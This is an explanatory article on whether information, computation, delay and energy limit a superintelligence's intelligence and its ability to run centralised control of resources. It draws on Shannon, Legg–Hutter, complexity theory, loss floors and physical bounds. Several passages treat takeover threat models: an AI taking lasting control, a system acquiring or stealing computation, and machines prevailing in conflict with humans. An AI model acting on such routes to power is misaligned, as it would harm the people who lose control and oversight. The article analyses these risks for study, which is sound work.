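# Information limits on intelligence and on centralised control of resources by a superintelligence

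## What does it mean to say that intelligence and control have information limits?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who fear such a system, and some who look forward to it, often imagine it growing until it can do almost anything and then running an economy or a planet from one centre. Information limits may hinder both steps. A mind can achieve only what its computation allows, it can act only on what it has learned about the world, and people can use or check its work only as far as they understand it. Similar limits apply to centralised control, in which one decision-maker directs the use of resources held across many places. The decision-maker has to find out what is happening in those places, work out what to do, and get instructions back in time.

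Hardly anyone disputes that such limits exist. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set an unusually high bar for superintelligence by requiring that the system reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They still call it "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It could not send a signal faster than light, measure anything with perfect precision, or speed up the processes of a living organism that it cannot simulate well enough. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge and could lose a game that it started at a disadvantage.

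It is hard to judge from such lists of limits what a superintelligence could do. Genewein and colleagues concede that theirs does not easily show whether one could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. The limits might take effect just above human level, or so far above it that they would make no difference to anyone living alongside the system.

### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

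Whether a limit on information is also a limit on intelligence depends on what the word means. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, worked through the definitions that psychologists had proposed and distilled them into one: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their set-up a system and its environment do nothing but exchange signals. The system sends out actions, and the environment returns observations together with a reward, a number that shows how well things are going. The more reward the system can expect across many different environments, the more intelligent it is. (Hutter's formal version averages over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to the simpler ones.)

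In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up, winning the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, one head turns up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. The best policy is to always guess "one", which wins half the rounds. A superintelligence that received only these signals would also win half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a better guess may exist, but the player can find it only by watching tosses, not by thinking harder before the first one.

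Ord describes a rival view on which intelligence is capability per unit of input, with inputs including training data and computation. The choice of definition matters when discussing limits, because a system might reach the best possible efficiency and still become more capable as its owners give it more data and chips. Legg and Hutter's definition fits questions about control better, because those questions concern what a system can bring about.

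### Measuring information

The units come from the engineer Claude Shannon's 1948 paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon deliberately left meaning out. In his theory, the amount of information depends on how many different messages the sender might have sent and how likely each was.

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The result of a fair coin toss is one bit. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which state something is in, so it measures uncertainty. If a parcel lies in one of eight boxes, all equally likely, the entropy is three bits, because three questions that each halve the possibilities will find it. For unequal probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

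H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Shannon gives the example of a source that emits four letters with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 if the letters were equally likely. The more predictable a source is, the fewer bits are needed to report its output, and a fully predictable source needs no reporting at all. A machine that prints the digits of π has an entropy of zero, since a machine at the receiving end could calculate the same digits. This favours a well-informed centre, because a head office with an excellent model of its branches needs to hear from them only when something surprising happens.

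Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one thing tells you, on average, about another. It equals the uncertainty before you learn the one thing minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y).

If a message narrows the search from eight boxes to four, it cuts the entropy from three bits to two, so the mutual information between the message and the parcel's location is one bit.

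Channel capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a link can carry information reliably. Shannon gave the example of a link that sends 1,000 binary symbols a second, of which noise flips one in a hundred. Its capacity is 919 bits a second, which is 71 less than the number of symbols that arrive correct, because the receiver does not know which 10 are wrong. If noise flipped half the symbols, the capacity would be zero, even though half would still arrive correct by chance. Shannon also proved that clever coding can make errors as rare as anyone likes at rates below capacity, but that no code can do this above capacity, however intelligent its designer.

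Latency is the delay between sending a signal and its arrival. A radio message from Earth takes roughly 4 to 21 minutes to reach Mars, based on figures in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), so a rover there has to steer itself around rocks. The paper gives these figures as round-trip times, but they fit a one-way journey, because light covers about 378 million kilometres in 21 minutes, which is close to the greatest distance between Earth and Mars.

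Capacity and latency are separate quantities. A cargo ship full of hard drives has an enormous capacity and a latency of weeks. But the two interact. Shannon noted that near-ideal coding generally requires a long delay at both ends, so pushing a link's data rate close to its capacity tends to delay each message.

### Where the bottleneck can sit

Low capacity or high latency can limit a system inside the machine, between the machine and the world, or between the machine and the people around it. Fixing the problem in one of these places may not help in the others.

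Inside the machine, the work runs across many chips that constantly pass numbers to one another and fetch more from memory. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies Shannon's theorem to this traffic: a model cannot produce tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, faster than its memory buses and network links allow. The tokens themselves are tiny. What fills the links is the mass of stored weights and intermediate results that go into each one. For a link with bandwidth B, signal power S and noise power N, the capacity is

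C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

With a bandwidth of one million hertz and a signal 1,023 times as strong as the noise, the link's capacity is 10 million bits per second. Doubling the signal's power raises it only to about 11 million. Engineers can and do add more links, so spending more money can relieve this bottleneck to a large extent.

Spending more money helps less when a system has to learn from the outside world. Genewein and colleagues observe that weather, organisms, economies and societies run in real time, so where a simulation is not precise enough, the system has to wait for real events. A faster processor does not make the wheat in a field trial ripen sooner. How much this matters is in dispute. One common objection to rapid AI progress is that a system would need millions of worked examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t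 prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines such obstacles and concludes that they would slow a runaway process of AI improving AI but not prevent it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite estimates that put conscious human reasoning as low as 60 bits per second. At that rate, a person concentrating for ten hours would take in about 2.2 million bits, which Shannon's noisy link would deliver in around 40 minutes. The comparison is crude because it ignores how useful the bits are, and one good summary can be more useful than a large volume of raw logs. But the human rate stays roughly fixed while the machine's output grows.

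*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) makes the stronger claim that as a system's predictions approach the best that information allows, a human observer must understand them less and less. Its main illustration is Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. This example doesn't fully support the claim, because human experts first took the move for a mistake but later recognised it as decisive. In any case, the limits of human understanding most constrain a system whose owners want to approve every major decision. A system that acts without approval is constrained by them only where it needs people to cooperate.

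### The owner of everything

Economists studied a version of this problem a century ago. Market prices come from trade between separate owners, so an actor who controlled all the land, factories, ships and every other resource would have no competitors, but also no market prices. If it had to decide whether steel should go into bridges or turbines, there would be no rival bids to show what the steel was worth in either use. Ludwig von Mises concluded in 1920, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount, that without private ownership of the means of production, no genuine market prices for capital goods can form, so a planner (a single decision-maker who allocates an economy's resources by instruction) has no way to allocate them efficiently. Friedrich Hayek later added that the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people.

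The actor also loses independent judgements. Competitors, critics and customers who can go elsewhere sometimes notice a mistake that the centre has missed, and they have their own reasons to act on it. Copies of the actor might not replace them. In terms of mutual information, two advisers who always give the same answer tell you no more than one. Genewein and colleagues treat as an open question how far a group of near-identical models, working from different prompts and contexts, can achieve the gains of a diverse group.

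Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, subtitled "Even superintelligence needs a price", draws an analogy between a superintelligence and the central planners of the past. The analogy is weak in one respect, because those planners were humans with slow communications. According to Genewein and colleagues, low bandwidth typically constrains centralisation in human organisations, and AI systems could exchange far more information. An AI chief executive might, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee. So whether the analogy holds depends largely on whether a planner's main difficulty is too little bandwidth, or whether some of the knowledge it needs is created only when independent people trade and disagree.

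### What "self-limiting" could mean

Centralised capability is self-limiting if its growth creates problems that stop or reverse centralisation. People who call it self-limiting can mean quite different things.

The claim may mean that ability has a ceiling. Ord describes how a self-improving system's growth could level off, either because little room for improvement remains or because the system's size and complexity hold it back. In the second case, growth could stop well short of any optimum.

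Or they may mean that the centre cannot use its resources well. Even a very capable centre may send parts to the wrong factory because reports came late or nobody sent them. Such a centre wastes a great deal but remains in charge.

The claim can also mean that a centre that adapts slowly loses ground to less centralised competitors. This holds only if those competitors can still win, and a small advantage might be enough to remove them. Hutter (2012) suggests in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that even if intelligence has an upper bound, a tiny lead near that bound could decide who survives. Ord likewise warns that self-improvement could widen the gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

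Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. For example, a limit on intelligence doesn't imply that a superintelligence couldn't dominate humans, because the limit could be far above human ability. Evidence that centralised control wastes resources also doesn't show that it weakens the ruler, unless somebody can exploit the waste.

The distinction matters because in one class of catastrophe, a single AI system, or the few people who direct it, takes lasting control of everyone else. If concentrated power corrects itself, this is less likely, and governments might reasonably spend more of their effort on other dangers. The writer Luke Drago argues that centralisation through AI is probably easier to fight than many believe, because people have historically resisted planners who tried to survey and direct them, and because hidden knowledge is hard to capture.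 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect powerful AI to favour centralised decisions on balance, and they warn that centralised economic power can bring centralised political power with it. The speed of any correction also matters, since one that took fifty years would be little use to people who lost their say at the start.

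## Does computation put a ceiling on intelligence?

Computation does put a ceiling on intelligence in one precise sense. Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into a formula, and no machine of any size could exceed the formula's maximum value. It is much harder to say how far below that maximum humans are.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

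- π (pi) is the system under test, meaning anything that chooses actions on the basis of what it has observed so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment: the rule that fixes which observations and rewards follow from the system's actions. Chess is one environment, and the coin-guessing game is another.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
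- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the system can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

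The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of program, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. This weighting applies Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

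A system's score on this scale depends heavily on its breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter think a crude learner would score higher just by keeping a table of which actions had led to reward after which observations, because so many environments contain some simple regularity to exploit.

AIXI, a theoretical system Hutter devised earlier, gets the top score. At each step it considers every environment in E that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to simpler ones, works through all possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general, and even if one could, the sum over possible futures would be far too large to carry out.

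AIXI could still fail. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. For twelve rounds, answering "Yes" wins the note. On the thirteenth, the questioner shoots anyone who answers "Yes". The most intelligent choice given the evidence is therefore fatal, while a player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. The formula's maximum is the best a system can expect to do with the information it has, which is far short of omnipotence.

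There are three reasons not to rely on the exact scores. The shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language, and Legg and Hutter accept that a different language can change how systems rank, though they expect the effect to be small for very capable systems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. Any practical test also has to approximate the measure, because it is computable only in the limit (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*).

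Changing the weights would not remove the ceiling, though. Legg and Hutter capped the total reward in every environment at 1, so any weights with a finite sum give the score an upper bound. To that extent the ceiling comes from how they built the scale, and it may not mark the point where a real system would stop becoming more useful or more dangerous.

### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the open world

Hutter later used simple games to ask what an upper bound would mean in practice. If the world consisted only of tic-tac-toe, a system could learn a perfect strategy by playing against itself, and after that more speed or cleverness would not improve its results.

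Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game and choose the best. The search is too large for anyone to run, so players can keep improving without ever reaching perfect play. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. The real world is vastly richer than either game. Intelligence there may have no upper limit, although Hutter takes the existence of AIXI to suggest that it does.

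Whether intelligence "explodes" can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that perfect chess has an intelligence I of 1, and that programs improve steadily from 0 towards it. There is no explosion on this scale. If the same programs are scored by 1/(1 − I) instead, a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and one at 0.999 scores 1,000. The score grows without limit as the programs approach perfection, although their moves are the same on either scale. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a step of 0.001 seems like a tiny improvement wherever it occurs.

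Even so, a tiny lead might be decisive. Hutter compared this to a sports contest won by a split second, an analogy he admitted was weak. Chess ratings are a better example. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the writer Gwern, compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected 94% of the points in a single game, which implies a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match if draws are ignored. Komodo did not play perfect chess either, so a lead can be decisive well below the ceiling.

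Hutter also separates intelligence from speed. If a system and its surroundings both run twice as fast, nothing changes from the inside. If only the system speeds up, it has longer to think about each observation and should decide better, but there is probably a limit to what it can extract from the same few facts. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes a similar argument from the computer scientist Toby Walsh that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

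Speed and intelligence can't be cleanly separated, since many programs give better answers when they have longer to run. Hutter concedes that the boundary is hard to draw. Its exact location may not matter much for judging danger, because a system that did a year of ordinary expert work every day would be formidable even if a human could have had each of its thoughts.

### Problems that grow too fast

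Chess is one of many problems with a known method of solution that would take far too long to run. Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The number grows slowly for some problems, but for others it grows exponentially with every known method that always gives the exact answer.

An official choosing which of n projects to fund has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so each extra project doubles the work of checking them all. The table shows the largest n that a computer could handle in an hour if the work grows as 2ⁿ and, for comparison, as n².

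| Speed of the computer | Largest n if the cost is n² | Largest n if the cost is 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| A billion steps a second | 1.9 million | 41 |
| A thousand times faster | 60 million | 51 |
| A million times faster | 1.9 billion | 61 |

A computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more projects in the same time, because 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰. With 100 projects, even the fastest machine in the table would need about 40 million years.

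Some critics conclude that superintelligence will be a disappointment. The technology writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes at length, suspects that designing better minds is itself a problem of this sort. Suppose the difficulty grows only with the square of the intelligence aimed at. A system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 1.4 times as intelligent as that team, which is 70% as intelligent as the system itself, and there would be no runaway. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that people who push forward the boundary of computationally hard problems need not, at least for now, fear a lack of work. More recently Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, complained that fears about AI rest on intuitions about a word with no technical definition, and proposed complexity theory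 as a sturdier foundation. (Legg and Hutter did supply a technical definition, but not one that anybody can compute.)

Gwern spells out the assumptions the argument needs. Most tasks that matter must be hard in the theorists' sense. Hard tasks must be solvable only at small sizes, so that the best system manages only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Slightly larger cases must bring only slightly larger rewards, and those rewards must not build up over time. Gwern thinks each assumption is doubtful or false.

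### What hardness leaves open

The standard example for the claim that important tasks are computationally hard is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. It is NP-hard, meaning roughly that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most theorists believe that no such method exists. But, as *10 quick takes about AGI* also stresses, results of this kind concern deterministic methods that work on every possible case, including the most awkward ones a mathematician could construct.

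Actual cases are often much easier than the worst case. According to Gwern, solvers have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. A planning program solved an airport problem with 1.12 million yes-or-no variables, although checking every combination would have been hopeless with even a few dozen.

People can also accept a nearly optimal answer. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. This example also gives the critics some support, because a superintelligence planning the same tour could save at most about one kilometre in every 2,100. Some tasks therefore have a ceiling just above what people and their tools can do today. It would take a separate argument to show that persuasion, weapons design or AI research is like that.

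Changing a problem is often easier than solving it. A warehouse robot that can't navigate as well as a person can follow barcodes stuck to the floor. Naam gave protein folding as an example of a problem that can be exponentially hard, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins without solving the general case. Gwern's most telling example comes from the documents Edward Snowden leaked about the US National Security Agency. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones. The agency mostly avoided solving these problems by intercepting computers in the post, planting bugs in hardware, stealing keys and tapping cables.

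Naam's calculation is also flawed because a system could copy itself, so it would never need to settle for a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam assumes a fixed amount of computation too, but a capable system could earn, buy or steal more, at least until it reached physical limits on energy and heat.

Complexity still matters. If a problem is hard even to approximate, or hard in typical cases, a superintelligence may well be unable to solve it. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month, in a post called *The Mathocalypse*, that the result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. This applies only to worst cases, but it does limit how far approximation can get around hardness.

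But an official who can't find the best set of 100 projects can still outdo a rival by finding a better set than the rival does. Gwern quotes Aaronson arguing similarly that machines in a conflict with humans would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones evolution gave people, not the ability to solve arbitrary hard problems quickly.

### The floor under prediction

Learning has a different kind of limit, which more thinking cannot remove. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and they score it by its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The model's overall loss is the average over every token in a test text.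 A probability of one half for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty gives 0.

Suppose the text is a record of fair coin tosses. The best possible model gives heads a probability of one half every time, and its average loss is 0.69 nats, or one bit. A model that gave heads 90% every time would average 1.20 nats. In general, the average loss equals the entropy of the text plus a penalty for any mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Training can shrink the penalty towards zero, but it can't reduce the entropy.

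Researchers build this floor into their scaling laws, the formulas that predict how loss falls as developers train larger models on more text. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. If a is 0.3, a model ten times as large has half the second term, and a model a hundred times as large has a quarter of it, while E stays where it is. Since nobody can train an infinite model, E is an extrapolation, and it holds only for a particular kind of text and method of training.

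*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI's chief scientist on 22 November 2026, describes modern AI as mostly training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. It reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code, which lets outsiders judge unusually well how close to the floor those models might be. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% on the correct token.

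Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for the evaluation group METR by fitting two straight lines to the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the models were close to the floor, their progress should have been flattening out. At 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in about five years, but the decline has to slow before then because code always contains some choices that nobody could predict.

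The bend in the curve may have an ordinary cause. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that one of its executives described the model of around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On that account, the recent slope reflects OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Ord's worry that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series, which may affect the comparison. Nobody knows where the floor is, and Pachocki himself lists this "unknown floor" among the problems with using loss as a safety limit, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in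 *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

The lowest loss a model can reach is also a poor guide to how capable it can become. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect that stage at all. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while their reasoning improved enormously.

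A model can also be very capable despite a high loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, since it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could do almost any job. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the sharp break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two general indices of capability. To explain this mismatch, METR's researchers hypothesise that models differ in how well they use a longer answer.

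Average loss can also hide rare but important improvements. Suppose that a million tokens of text include 100 that only a deep understanding of the subject could predict, and a new model raises their probability from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by 0.00045, about as much as OpenAI's models improved in a week during the slow years. As with Hutter's two scales for chess, a small improvement on one measure might be a large one on another. A model could therefore be very near the floor and still have important abilities to gain.

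### How far above human level?

Hutter saw no good argument that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. He granted that people might already be almost optimal at achieving goals, and wrote, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." Gwern notes that a mouse has about 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about 113 times as many as a cat. Neither the mouse nor the human seems to be smarter by the same factor, so extra neurons probably bring diminishing returns. Yet humans have remade the planet and driven many other species extinct, so greater intelligence can have enormous consequences even if returns keep diminishing.

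Mathematics offers a more direct test. Theorem proving is on Gwern's list of tasks that are hard in the theorists' sense, and Myhrvold expected such work to keep people busy. If human mathematicians had been close to a ceiling, machines should have struggled to go much further. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to a Live Science article from that month, about 10,000 AI agents (models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools) found it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent.

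*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026 by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how much of the Navier–Stokes method was OpenAI's own, and OpenAI denies having seen his unpublished work. Their dispute has little bearing on whether computation puts a ceiling on intelligence, because Buckmaster's later proof of a stronger result also relied heavily on AI.

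These results are strong evidence against a ceiling near human level in mathematics, but weaker evidence about other fields. A computer can check a proof step by step, so a system can make millions of attempts and identify which ones worked without new observations of the world. A system that designs drugs or runs a supply chain gets slower feedback, much of it ambiguous.

The results are also consistent with a ceiling, because AI solved particular problems without finding a fast way to solve all problems of a given type. The P versus NP question is whether such a way exists, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Quanta Magazine described the question as still open on 3 December 2026. If the answer were yes and the method were practical, much of the complexity argument would fail. Aaronson expects the answer to be no, and wrote in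 November 2026 that a proof now felt "not far" away. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also expects a no, but does not expect to live to see a proof by a human or a machine. A proof that the answer is no would establish a permanent limit on every conventional computer and, as Aaronson has pointed out, plausibly on human brains too.

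## How do distance, delay and energy limit a single large mind?

Complexity theory counts the steps in a computation but leaves out their physical requirements. In a real machine, each step takes time and usually energy, and the parts that carry out the steps take up space, so signals have to travel between them. Physics sets a limit on each of these. No one on Earth will come near most of the limits, but the speed of light already affects how companies build and train AI systems.

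### Energy, speed and memory

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum cost of forgetting. When a computer erases a bit, a component that might have held a 0 or a 1 ends up holding a 0 either way. The basic laws of motion never merge two different pasts into one present, so the lost distinction has to go somewhere, and it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least energy that an erasure can turn into heat is

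E = kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of deep space, it is a hundred times lower.

The limit applies only to erasing information. As Seth Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run entirely in steps that could also run backwards, and in principle such steps need not give off heat. Anders Sandberg points out two exceptions that would matter to a large mind in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999). Correcting an error always erases information, because several wrong states have to turn into one right state. And a machine that observes an unpredictable world can't count on undoing what it has taken in, so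 in effect it must either keep every observation or spend energy to delete it.

Energy limits how fast a computer can run, because a physical system needs a minimum time to change from one state to a clearly different one, and that time is longer when the system has less energy. Lloyd calculated that a computer with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations a second, where h is Planck's constant. For a one-kilogram computer that converted all its mass to energy, the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among more processors leaves this total unchanged, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly. *Bremermann's limit in cGh-physics* (2009) traces a similar idea to a 1962 paper by Hans Bremermann. In its usual form, Bremermann's limit is a quarter of Lloyd's, and Lloyd reports that critics faulted Bremermann's derivation for misreading the uncertainty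 principle.

Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits how much information a region can store. A region of radius R that contains energy E has a finite number of distinguishable states and can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram in a one-litre space, based on the number of states radiation could take up there, is far below this bound.

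The table compares these limits with current hardware. The chip is Nvidia's H100, which draws about 700 watts. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) says it performs at most 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers.

| Limit | Bound | Hardware now |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer: energy to erase one bit at room temperature | at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation |
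| Bremermann: bits a kilogram can process | at most 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ a second | roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second |
| Lloyd: operations a kilogram can perform | at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ a second | roughly 10¹⁵ a second |
| Lloyd: memory of a kilogram in one litre | about 2 × 10³¹ bits | 8 × 10¹² bits (a one-terabyte drive) |
| Bekenstein: memory of a kilogram in a one-litre sphere | at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits | 8 × 10¹² bits |

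Nobody knows how to build anything near the limits on speed and memory. Lloyd's computer would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. Lloyd's lower estimate, for a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores a bit on each atom, is 10⁴⁰ operations a second, still trillions of trillions of times an H100's speed. The computer scientist Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, treats the matter in the universe as a definite upper limit on intelligence and adds that we are obviously far from it.

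The energy limit is much closer. An H100 uses about 120 million times as much energy per operation as the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit. But one operation on 8-bit numbers probably erases a few hundred bits inside the chip, so the real gap may be a factor of a few hundred thousand.

### Why delay binds first

Engineers have almost no room left to reduce signal delay. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. A chip that runs two billion cycles a second completes each cycle in half a nanosecond, in which light could travel 15 centimetres. Signals in a chip's wiring are slower. Sandberg assumes a tenth of the speed of light in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* At that speed, a signal would travel 1.5 centimetres per cycle, about half the width of a large chip.

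Long links come even closer to the limit. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial system that runs two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (WEKA, 2026), an advertisement from one of the suppliers, puts the round trip at 0.9 milliseconds. Light in glass fibre, which travels about a third slower than in a vacuum, would need 0.83 milliseconds for the same trip. A superintelligence that redesigned everything except the fibre could therefore cut the delay by less than a tenth.

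The next table gives delays at the full speed of light. The last column shows how much thinking time a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would have between asking a question and getting the reply.

| Distance | One way | Round trip | Thinking time until the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a chip (3 cm) | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.2 nanoseconds | 0.2 microseconds |
| Across a data centre (300 m) | 1 microsecond | 2 microseconds | 2 milliseconds |
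| To the far side of the Earth (20,000 km) | 67 milliseconds | 133 milliseconds | 2.2 minutes |
| To the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes |
| To Mars | 4 to 21 minutes | 8 to 42 minutes | 6 to 29 days |

Through fibre, a reply from the far side of the Earth takes at least 0.2 seconds, which a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would experience as at least 3.3 minutes. The mind loses this time only if it has nothing else to do, for example when it is working through a proof and needs the result of one step before it can start the next.

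Sandberg measures the problem with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time).

A human brain is about 0.1 metres long and its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so a signal crosses it in about a millisecond. A neuron's cycle also takes about a millisecond, so S, the ratio of crossing time to cycle time, is roughly 1. When S is much larger than 1, each part completes many steps before signals from the other parts arrive.

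Sandberg also estimated how far a mind could spread out before delays began to slow it down. The human mind takes some hundreds of milliseconds to act as a whole, and light covers 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. A mind at human speed could therefore span the Earth without being slowed by delays. A mind 1,000 times faster would have to fit within 30 kilometres, and one a million times faster within 30 metres.

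### One tight mind or many loose parts

Packing a computer into a small space reduces delay but makes it harder to cool. A sphere's volume grows faster than its surface, so a larger computer has less surface through which to cool each part. Sandberg's post gives the maximum radius of a sphere that cools only by radiating heat. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, somewhat more than current processors produce, the sphere reaches the melting point of the most heat-resistant materials at a radius of 29 centimetres. At the heat output of a human brain, the radius could reach two kilometres. Pumping coolant through the computer allows it to be larger, but the pipes take up room and push the processors further apart.

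Running circuits more slowly also allows a larger machine. In the same post, slowing certain circuits to 3% of their speed cuts their heat a thousandfold and raises the maximum radius from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The larger machine performs far more operations in total, even though each part is slower. But a planet-sized machine whose parts all stay synchronised could run at only about 25 cycles a second.

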